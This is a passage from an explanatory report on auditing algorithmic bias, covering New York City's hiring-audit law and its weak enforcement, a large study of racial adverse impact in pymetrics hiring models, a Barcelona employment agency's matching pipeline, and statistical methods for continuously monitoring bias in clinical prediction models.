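| All 50 belong to the group | 0.27 to 0.60 | 0.53 to 1.20 |
| 20 belong to the group | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Any number may belong, and the software selected 20 of the 50 | 0.31 to 0.50 | 0.62 to 1.00 |

The 70% and 28% figures count the ratios that would be below 0.8 in the worst case, not those that actually are. The first assumption is extreme, since the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. The second may be too mild, since the research that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed suggested that people who withhold their race or sex are unlikely to resemble those who give it. Still, the figures show that many ratios of 0.8 or higher would fall below 0.8 with a plausible change in the missing data.

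Even a small amount of missing data can make an audit's ratios very uncertain. In the city's sample audit of a program that selects applicants, 250 people, about 9% of everyone assessed, are in an unknown category. The program selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a reported ratio of 0.84. If all 250 unknown people were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them were selected. For the 41 Native American applicants, whose reported ratio is 0.85, the same calculation gives a range from 0.12 to 1.78.

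Auditors could narrow these ranges without asking applicants for more information, because they usually have the software's decisions on the unknown applicants, as in the last row of the table. If the software selected 20 of the 50, the group's selection rate is lowest if only the 30 rejected applicants belong to it (40 ÷ 130) and highest if only the 20 selected applicants do (60 ÷ 120). Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish the results for unknown applicants and a range for each ratio, neither of which the law requires.

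The city forbids auditors to fill the gap with inferred data, such as guesses about people's race or sex based on their names. This rule prevents wrong guesses from putting people in the wrong group, which could hide a real disparity. But it also leaves the auditor dependent on what applicants choose to disclose, which makes it more important to publish the missing ranges.

### How the city enforced the law

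In June 2025 the head of the department that enforces the law told the City Council that the department had struggled because it was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law from the administration that passed it (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the department had not received many complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach". Gerchick and colleagues, writing at about the same time, knew of no enforcement action.

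The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he judged enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor RiskTemplate.

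These were potential violations, and some might have had innocent explanations. But the difference between one and 17 is too large for borderline cases to explain, which suggests that the department's reviewers missed faults that other officials could see. The sample of 32 is too small to show how common violations are across the city.

The department relied heavily on complaints and received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, another vendor's guide. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by making 12 calls to the helpline. Only three callers reached the right place, while eight were sent to the state Labor Department and one was told to go back to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. To complain, a job seeker would have to suspect that an employer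 used covered software, find that the audit or notice was missing, and then reach the right place through the helpline.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the consultants Timko and Schmidt, lists further findings, including incomplete documentation and little proactive enforcement. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits, so it stands to gain if employers expect a crackdown. They report that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

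Sam Levine, a former director of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in October he set out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. It is not clear whether any of these changes has yet led to a fine under Local Law 144.

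New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The study could look at what happens to people, which the yearly audits don't measure. Wright and colleagues concluded in 2024 that researchers could not tell whether Local Law 144 was reducing discrimination, increasing it or just making it harder to monitor.

More staff would help the department check the audits that employers publish, but would not alone solve the problem of null compliance. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the department before they use a tool. A register would preserve old results, and people would no longer have to search careers pages for audits, but it would still omit employers who had decided that their software was exempt. The department would need to ask employers that have published no audit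 what software they use and how much weight they give it. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. WilmerHale says the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but it is describing the department's consumer protection work, and it is unclear how far that power extends to hiring.

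## Hiring outcomes after a vendor removed bias before release

New York City makes employers measure the bias of their hiring software but doesn't make them correct it. The vendor pymetrics set itself a stricter rule, testing each model for bias before an employer could use it and withholding any that failed. In May 2026 researchers published results for more than three million of its real applicants, which show how unbiased outcomes were after release.

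### How pymetrics corrected its models

People who applied to a pymetrics client played at least twelve short online games, which measured traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a job, pymetrics had 50 to 100 of the employer's best performers play the same games, then trained the model to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database. The model recommended applicants who played like the best performers. It never received anyone's race or sex.

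*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* describes how pymetrics corrected its models for bias, a process that Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues audited in the summer of 2020. A data scientist at pymetrics searched for the set of game measurements that predicted performance best with the least bias, then ran the model on a reference group of past players, usually more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each racial group and sex. If any group's impact ratio fell below 0.8, pymetrics would not release the model. A second data scientist reviewed the work. The auditors tried corrupting the training data but could not get a biased model through these checks.

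The company paid for this audit, but before seeing the findings. The auditors did not cover the company's checks on real applicants after release. In its marketing paper *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), pymetrics says it makes "frequent checks" at that stage.

Results from a reference group may not hold for a particular job, because the job's applicants may differ from that group. Suppose a model recommends 60% of people who are used to timed tests and 40% of people who aren't, whatever their race. In the reference group, half of each racial group is used to such tests, so the model recommends 50% of every group and the impact ratio is 1.00. But for one job, 80% of Group A's applicants are used to timed tests and only 20% of Group B's. The same model, unchanged, recommends 56% of Group A's applicants and 44% of Group B's, a ratio of 0.79.

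### Results for real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from December 2018 to December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The employers spanned 11 industries, including finance, manufacturing and warehousing, and about half had annual revenue above $5 billion. The vendor supplied the data under a contract that let it remove confidential information but not block the findings.

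On average, pymetrics did not recommend 42% of applications. Employers could still consider those applicants, but probably rarely did because each position received an average of 2,404 applications. The researchers therefore counted the applications that were not recommended as rejected.

For each position, the researchers compared every racial group with the group that had the highest selection rate. They recorded adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. The headline figure of 10.62% for adverse impact against Black applicants therefore refers to 82 of the 772 positions tested, not to all 1,746 positions.

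| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected for multiple tests | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 | 82 | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 | 47 | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 | 6 | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 17 | 4 | 0.5% |

Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, or 26% of all the applications they made. If pymetrics had recommended those applications at the same rate as the most selected group's, another 11,513 would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications. Adverse impact by gender was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

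Testing before release therefore did not prevent unequal outcomes in some positions. The study can't show why, but Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suspects that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, as she told Smith (2026) in an interview for *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone close to poverty may treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspects that the employees whose play trained the models were not very diverse. The vendor, pymetrics, may also have departed from its standard procedure for some models, since Wilson and colleagues found that it sometimes customised its bias tests for a client. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request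 for comment.

### Why a pooled figure hides gaps

In an earlier published analysis, researchers at pymetrics pooled applications to all positions and found no racial gap large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. When Bommasani and colleagues also pooled applications, they found recommendation rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, an acceptable ratio of 0.90.

A ratio pooled across two jobs can be perfect even when neither job's own ratio is. In an invented example, each group sends 100 applications to each job.

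| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Group A is at a disadvantage in the finance job and Group B in the warehouse job. Both ratios are below 0.8, but the gaps cancel out exactly across the two jobs. A Group A applicant rejected for the finance job gains nothing from other Group A members having an advantage in the warehouse job.

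Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary of their study, uses a similar example, and Bana told Smith that they found roughly this pattern. Their figures suggest that dilution mattered more than cancellation. White applicants faced adverse impact in only four positions, which suggests that few models strongly favoured Black applicants. In the 82 positions, the shortfall was about 29 recommendations per 100 applications from Black applicants. Across all their applications, it was only about 7 per 100, too little to bring the pooled ratio below 0.8.

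Pooling can also produce a gap that no single job has. Suppose one job accepts 60% of applicants from every group and another accepts 20%. If Group A sends 20 applications to the first job and 80 to the second, 28 succeed. If Group B does the reverse, 52 succeed. The pooled ratio is 0.54, even though each job accepts both groups at the same rate. US guidelines on employee selection avoid both errors by assessing each job separately. New York City's rules, however, let auditors pool data from several employers.

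### Chance, the law and the missing comparison

If the models treated everyone alike, testing 772 positions at the usual 5% significance level would still produce about 39 false alarms. The uncorrected tests found significant gaps in 136 positions. The researchers then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, a stricter test that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Of the 82 positions that remained significant, about four could be due to chance, so chance cannot explain the overall result.

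About 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers think they undercounted adverse impact because many positions had too few stated answers to test. They probably did undercount the positions with adverse impact, but the ratios could be too high or too low, as in New York City's audits.

Under US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove illegal discrimination. An employer may be able to show that the test serves a business need and that no less discriminatory method would serve it as well. Bommasani and colleagues could not judge either point, since they didn't know how well the models predicted performance or which alternatives pymetrics had considered. US law may not apply to some of the positions. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, while 54% gave none, and the most common city was London.

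The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody knows what would have happened without the tool, or with its models left uncorrected. Perhaps 20% of positions would have shown adverse impact without the correction. Stanford HAI goes too far when it says the tools "increase racial bias", because the study has no comparison that could show an increase.

The available comparisons with other screening methods conflict. In its marketing paper, pymetrics cites a review of résumé studies in which white applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, an impact ratio of about 0.74, which is worse than the company's pooled 0.90. But Bommasani and colleagues cite a large experiment that found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, below their own figure of 10.62%. Neither comparison is fair, because the experiments used similar invented applications under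 different names, while real applicants differ in many ways.

Employers could collect better evidence themselves by letting a random sample of applicants past the screen and seeing how they do, as Bana advises. An employer could then learn whether the people its model rejects would have performed well, and whether the screen is worth the gap it creates.

### One vendor, many rejections

The researchers also asked whether the same people were rejected repeatedly. An applicant's game results stayed on file for up to 330 days, so someone who applied to two employers in that time got two decisions based on one performance. In 42 cases, employers shared a model, and a rejection by one meant a rejection by the other.

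Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% of people would have been rejected from all four and 0.02% from all ten. The study's baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate, was also well below the observed rates. However, only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people, and 84% of applicants applied to just one position.

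Some of this excess would probably exist without a shared vendor, because separate employers may also agree that an applicant is weak. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with the name experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and found that repeated rejections there were as common as chance would predict. But the experimenters had made the applications about equally attractive, so there were no weak candidates for every firm to reject. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that sharing a vendor caused the excess at pymetrics.

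In a simulation run at the researchers' request, pymetrics applied 495 models to a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 of them. Each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But to bring their risk of being rejected for every position below 0.1%, applicants would have had to apply to 25 positions similar to those they had chosen, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

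Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether a shared algorithm excludes more people from work. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. If both use the same ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, which leaves one person without a job. The number is the same if the firms use different rankings. When the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left without a job, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

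This is a good answer to the claim that shared algorithms raise unemployment, but it is less convincing when firms hire repeatedly. With a fixed shared ranking, the same candidate may come last every time, while separate rankings are more likely to spread rejections among candidates. A year without work for one person is arguably worse than four months without work for each of three people. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that a single algorithm could make discrimination easier to find. The pymetrics study partly supports this, since one vendor's records were enough to compare 156 employers.

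### An employment agency followed through seven stages

A vendor's model handles only one step in hiring. *Applied and Filtered*, published in August 2026 by the audit firm Eticas, covers the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who chooses search terms and enters them into a commercial platform called TalentClue. The platform returns matching profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews and hires. The auditors analysed about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

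Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The difference was not statistically significant, so the process looked fair to women overall, although the shortlists were less even.

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
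| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women also matched with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average than those men matched with, and a gap of this kind appeared in 15 of 20 sectors. The records included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, employers or analysts may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

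The auditors argue that a test of the model alone would have missed these gaps. They could not run one because TalentClue kept its matching rules secret, and the check that did miss the gaps was the overall comparison of women and men. Testing TalentClue's search results by salary and working hours might have found some of them. But no test on people in the database could have shown that older people were absent from it. A search test would also have missed much of the drop in real estate and architecture, where women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. The platform had already found these women, though the order of its list may have influenced the analysts.

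It is unclear how much each stage contributed to the gaps. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency did not record which filters or search terms they used, or why they left someone off a shortlist. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, which might explain part of the gaps, and 24% of the records did not include a gender.

The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate correction. Shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved over the same period, which alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points. The rest of the reduction has no established cause. An auditor who visited only once would have reported a large or small gap, depending on the year.

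## Continuous bias monitoring of clinical models

Hospitals use software to predict which patients will develop sepsis, return within a month or turn out to have cancer. Their patients, equipment and software keep changing, so they have the same reason as Barcelona's employment agency to measure bias more than once.

### From a baseline to a decision

Suppose a hospital installs a model that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff first choose which groups to compare and which error matters most. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a proposed audit tool for clinical models, bases that choice on how people use the prediction. For sepsis, it would compare missed-case rates at a fixed alarm rate, because a missed patient loses hours of treatment and too many alarms lead nurses to ignore them. For a model that estimates the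 risk of dying in hospital, it would compare calibration, checking that about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk do die. Doctors use that estimate when they discuss the aims of treatment with families, so if it is too high for one group, patients in that group may lose care even though the model ranks patients correctly.

Staff then need a baseline, which they can get by running the model on their own patients for some weeks without showing anyone the scores. The developer's figures are a poor substitute because a model's performance can differ between sites. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) tested one model on mammograms from two sites and found that it caught 61% of the cancer images at one and 47% at the other.

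After launch, staff collect outcomes, calculate the gap for each new batch of patients and test whether it is unusually large. If it is, an alarm goes to a named person, who finds out why. The hospital then retrains the model, restricts it to patients for whom it works, or withdraws it.

### The cumulative sum method

The simplest alarm is a fixed limit, like the four-point trigger in the benefits office. It goes off after one unlucky week and stays silent if the gap settles just below the limit. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which comes from industrial quality control, adds up small excesses over time:

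S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the gap in week t, m is the usual gap, and k is the slack, an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h.

Suppose the sepsis model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, is usually two percentage points lower for Group B than for Group A. The hospital sets m = 0.02, k = 0.01 and h = 0.05. If the gap widens to 0.05 and stays there, each week adds 0.05 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.02 to the sum, and the alarm goes off in week three. The table compares this with a single bad week and with a smaller lasting change.

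| Week | Gap stays at 0.05 | Gap of 0.07 in week 1, then 0.02 | Gap stays at 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.06 (alarm) | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 4 | | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 5 | | 0 | 0.025 |
| 11 | | 0 | 0.055 (alarm) |

The bad week's effect on the sum fades without triggering an alarm. The gap of 0.035 would never exceed a four-point limit, but CUSUM detects it in week 11. If the sum weren't stopped at zero, several good months would push it below zero, and a real deterioration would have to bring it back up before anyone noticed.

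A steady gap triggers the alarm in the first week that t × (x − m − k) exceeds h. Doubling h to 0.10 would mean fewer false alarms from random fluctuations, but it would delay the alarm for a steady gap of 0.05 from week three to week six. Raising k also reduces false alarms, but it hides small lasting changes completely. With k at 0.01, a steady gap of 0.03 adds nothing to the sum, however long it lasts.

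Choosing m is partly an ethical decision, because a hospital that sets it at the usual gap treats existing bias as normal. If the model has always caught ten percentage points fewer of Group B's cases, m is 0.10 and this gap doesn't trigger the alarm. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) instead measures how far the gap in selection rates exceeds an acceptable level of 0.1. This detects models that never met the standard as well as those that met it and later slipped, though Narla tested it only on a simulated shift. A hospital could run both sums, one to detect deterioration and one to detect a gap that was too large from the start.

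### Why small groups are the hardest to protect

The weekly gaps in the example contain no random error, but real ones contain a lot. If p is the sensitivity in a group and n its number of true cases, the standard error of the difference between two groups is:

√[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B]

With a sensitivity of 90% and 50 true cases in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference in sensitivity between them is √(0.09/50 + 0.09/50), or 0.06. With 1,000 true cases in each group, it is about 0.013.

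Under the settings above, a gap of more than 0.08 in one week is enough to set off the alarm. With 50 cases per group and a true gap of 0.02, chance alone produces such a gap in about one week in six. With 1,000 cases per group, it almost never does. Only patients who develop sepsis count as cases, so if 5% of patients do, the hospital needs 1,000 patients from a group to get 50 cases.

The hospital can wait 20 weeks to collect 1,000 cases from the smaller group, or raise h for that group. Both options leave its members unprotected for longer. Ferrara uses the term "resolution limit of fairness" for the smallest disparity that a test can detect at a given group size. For a test with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, that limit is about 2.8 standard errors. This is 17 percentage points with 50 cases per group and about four with 1,000.

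Roy and colleagues show that a list of significant results can mislead when group sizes differ. In their synthetic patient data, the average gap between racial groups was 27 points, and it was significant for 11 of 16 diseases. A smaller gap of 19 points, between people with and without secure access to food, was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine true cases, while the smaller food-security group had 123. The gap between age groups was 11 points and never significant, but the test couldn't have reliably detected an age gap below 33 points. Roy and colleagues want every audit to report the smallest detectable gap next to the result, because a nonsignificant result can mean either that the model is fair or that a group had too few patients.

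Combining characteristics makes the groups even smaller. The same data contained 12,000 patients per disease, but the smallest test group of uninsured Black patients had 30 people.

Staff should also record which group did worse. If they record only the size of the gap, it will average nearly five percentage points by chance with 50 cases per group, even when the model is equally sensitive for both. This average rises as the number of cases falls, so a drop in patient numbers would look like growing bias.

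### A monitor for breast cancer detection

Kundu and colleagues tested CUSUM on real mammograms but simulated the drift. They trained a model on images from an Emory University collection of 217,672 mammograms from 20,128 people. The model caught 68% of the positive images overall, but only 51% of those from white participants aged 80 or over.

To simulate the passing of time, the researchers drew 200 random batches of 1,000 images. The first 100 had roughly the same mix of patients as the training data. In the rest, they raised the share of one group on which the model did poorly by 30 percentage points. That group was Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander participants in one run and people aged 80 or over in another.

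| Group whose share increased | False alarms | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 1 | 1 batch |
| Aged 80 or over | 4 | 2 batches |

A delay of one or two batches, or 1,000 to 2,000 mammograms, is short, but the simulated shift was very large. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander participants supplied less than 1% of the original images, and few clinics will see such a small group suddenly grow to almost a third of their patients. The researchers also chose k from 11 candidate values. If they used the same simulated batches to choose it, the results somewhat overstate the method's performance.

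A more serious limitation is that Kundu and colleagues monitored the model's sensitivity for all patients together. The alarm went off because more patients came from a group on which the model already performed poorly, while its performance within each group stayed the same. This kind of monitor would do little to detect worsening performance in a small group. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander participants accounted for 67 of the 7,346 positive images. If the model had begun to miss all 67, overall sensitivity would have fallen by less than one percentage point. To protect that group, a clinic would have to track the model's sensitivity for it separately, and an estimate based on 67 images would be noisy. Those images probably came from considerably fewer than 67 people, since each participant supplied about 11 images on average.

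### KAISEN and the choice of alarm limit

Roy and colleagues monitored a gap between groups, but all their patients were synthetic. They generated three random versions of the records for each of 16 diseases, giving 48 runs of 40 batches, with 1,200 patients per batch. From batch 20 onwards, they lowered the model's scores so that it missed more true cases among patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The monitor compared these patients with commercially insured patients and tracked either the gap in sensitivity or the gap in false positive rates, whichever was larger.

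The researchers tried three alarm limits, each a multiple of the standard deviation during the first eight batches.

| Alarm limit | Shifts detected | Average delay, if detected | False alarms | Average batches between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 batches | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 batches | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 batches | 11 | 52 |

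Raising the limit from its lowest value to its highest cut false alarms by more than 80% and lost only three detections. The average detection delay rose from about 1,800 patients to 3,400. This increase understates how much detection slowed, because the average excludes shifts the monitor never detected instead of counting them as very long delays.

Unexpectedly, all 27 false alarms at the middle limit came from one of the three random versions of the population, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. In the version with most of the misses, the gap had varied most during the baseline period, so the formula set the highest limit for the version where the shift was hardest to detect. Eight batches are also very few for setting a limit, since a standard deviation estimated from eight values is typically off by about a quarter.

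Three populations are too few to show how often this would happen in real hospitals, but the result is a good reason not to copy another hospital's alarm limit. Roy and colleagues recommend no default limit. They would have each hospital decide how many false alarms it can accept, set the limit using its own patients, and reset it when those patients change.

### What simulations leave open

These tests show how alarms respond to shifts that researchers designed, but they can't show how often or how fast the gap between groups widens in a working hospital. Kundu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on health records lost accuracy as the data changed, but a fall in overall accuracy may affect every group equally. The reversal of bias in Amsterdam showed that gaps can change outside a simulation.

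Better clinical evidence would come from studies that follow one model in several hospitals for years and report missed cases by group, along with every update to the model and every change in how staff recorded outcomes. Without this information, a researcher who finds that the gap between groups has widened can't tell whether the model, the patients or the record-keeping changed.

### After the alarm

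A bias investigation can reach the wrong conclusion without anyone noticing. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic to tell whether a disparity came from the model's reliance on misleading inputs or from errors in the recorded outcomes. It was correct in all 144 controlled cases when they specified the relevant inputs. When they specified unrelated inputs, it did not identify the model as the cause in any of 48 runs. It reported no material disparity in 36 and attributed the disparity to recording errors in the other 12. An investigator who trusted those 12 results would have corrected the data while the faulty model stayed in use.

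The obvious fix, recalibrating the risk scores separately for each insurance group, made the scores more accurate as probabilities in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates between groups in only 19. Setting a different alert threshold for each group narrowed that gap in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 points to 22. A hospital would need legal and clinical approval before using separate thresholds, because the software needs each patient's group when it makes a prediction and deliberately treats groups differently.

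Correcting a model after a false alarm can do harm. Narla applied group-specific thresholds to models in eight evaluations, most of them outside medicine. The thresholds reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where selection rates had differed by more than 20 points, and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where the rates had differed by less than 5 points. Four cases are weak evidence, but they support confirming an alarm with more data before changing a nearly fair model.

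Restricting the model is sometimes the better choice. Kundu and colleagues tried a separate threshold for patients aged 80 or over, which raised sensitivity by about 5% but left it well below the average for all patients. They suggest investigating other kinds of imaging for this age group. In the meantime, a clinic could stop relying on the model for these patients and have a second radiologist read their mammograms.

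### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A monitor can count a missed case only after the patient's outcome is known. Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Staff learn of a return on the day it happens, but must wait 30 days to confirm that a patient has not returned. If they count each patient as soon as the outcome is known, the first month's data will consist entirely of people who returned. They should therefore wait 30 days for every patient, which means that an alarm that needs three weeks of patients will come more than seven weeks after the gap between patient groups widened.

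Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues developed software for this kind of delay (*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, 2025). It links each prediction to the later outcome through the person's identifier, and its fairness rules can include a time limit. They tested it on simulated job and university applications and on records from COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, so its value in a hospital is still unproven. While waiting for outcomes, staff can watch figures that are available immediately, such as the share of each group that the model flags. A sudden change in those figures justifies a closer look, but staff can't tell from it who was flagged wrongly.

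A hospital never learns some patients' outcomes. A patient may return to a different hospital, or a doctor may not test for sepsis because the model gave no warning. In the second case, a patient with undiagnosed sepsis is not counted as a missed case, so the model looks more sensitive than it is. As in the benefits office, staff would need to review a random sample of the cases that the model did not flag.

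The recorded outcome may also be a biased substitute for the one that matters. Roy and colleagues cite a widely used model, described by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that was supposed to find patients with the greatest health needs but had learned to predict their costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the model gave them lower scores. A monitor that compared its predictions with actual costs could have run for years without raising an alarm. The Emory mammograms raise a milder version of this concern. Most of the positive images were ones a radiologist had rated suspicious, without proof of cancer, so the model's sensitivity partly measures its agreement with radiologists.

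Group data can also be missing. The two-site mammogram collection had no information on race, so nobody could use it to test for racial bias. In the Emory collection, race was unknown for nearly 6% of images. A hospital could publish a range for each gap, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend for hiring audits. It should also note when its registration form changes, because the gap can jump if patients begin to describe themselves differently, even if the model stays the same.

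### Outcomes that the model changes

A useful model changes the outcomes that staff later use to judge it. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups would deteriorate without treatment, and the sepsis model flags 80 in each group. Nurses respond faster to alerts about Group A, perhaps because its patients are on better-staffed wards.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate without treatment | 100 | 100 |
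| Flagged by the model | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged, treated and saved from deteriorating | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged but deteriorated anyway | 40 | 60 |
| Not flagged, and deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 40 ÷ 60 = 67% | 60 ÷ 80 = 75% |

The model's sensitivity is 80% for both groups, but the sensitivity calculated from the records is eight points lower for Group A, the group that gets better care. A manager who acted on these figures might lower the alert threshold for Group A and direct even more of the nurses' attention to its patients. The measure doesn't capture the real problem, which is the slower response to Group B.

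This effect begins when nurses first see the alerts. A baseline from the silent trial period does not include it, so the monitor may raise an alarm soon after launch even though the model works as before. Staff can reduce the distortion by using an outcome that treatment is less likely to prevent, such as a laboratory-confirmed infection, and by recording when each patient received antibiotics. Recording response times by group would also show the difference in care.

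### Models updated between checks

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) notes that a thorough audit can take several months, during which the owner may want to replace the model. An earlier approach required the new model to give the same answers on the cases the auditor had checked, which effectively forbids any real change if there are enough cases.

Ajarra and Basu instead ask the owner to tell the auditor which models the owner might switch to. The auditor uses a sample of the current model's decisions to estimate its gap in selection rates, then looks for models in that set with the same gap. In what they call weak auditing, the auditor only has to find one. In strong auditing, the auditor identifies all of them, and the owner can switch between them without changing the audited result. Ajarra and Basu prove that both are possible for any finite set of models,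 given enough data, but that the guarantee fails for some infinite sets.

The practical lesson for a hospital is probably to have the developer name the permitted updates in advance. The method covers less than a hospital needs. Ajarra and Basu extend their framework to overall prediction error, but the fairness results concern selection rates. Two sepsis models could both flag 10% of each group but differ greatly in which patients they flag, so one might miss far more of Group B's true cases. A model chosen for having the right gap between groups among last year's patients may also have a different gap among this year's.

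A hospital should log which model version made each prediction and run the old and new versions on the same recent patients before switching. It should then restart the cumulative sum but keep the old acceptable limit. If it also recalculates the usual gap after each update, each in a series of small deteriorations could become the new baseline.

### How many US hospitals check for bias

The most detailed national figures come from a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records. Those hospitals also reported how many of their models they had evaluated on their own data.

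| Type of evaluation, 2024 | At least a few models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% |

The share that checked all or most models for bias rose from 44% in 2023, a large improvement for one year. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same increase, but it used the same survey, so it does not independently confirm the rise.

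The survey asked about bias and about monitoring separately, so these figures don't show how many hospitals monitor bias after installation. A hospital that tested one model for bias before launch and later tracked another model's accuracy would answer yes to both questions. Since 74% of these hospitals answered yes to one question and 79% to the other, at least 53% did both, but possibly never for the same model.

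A further 21% did not know whether anyone had checked their models for bias, and only about 5% said they had checked none. The chief information officer typically answered the survey, and if that officer doesn't know, a warning about bias may not reach anyone who can act on it. The hospitals also reported on themselves, and about half of those invited did not respond, although the researchers weighted the results to correct for differences such as size and location.

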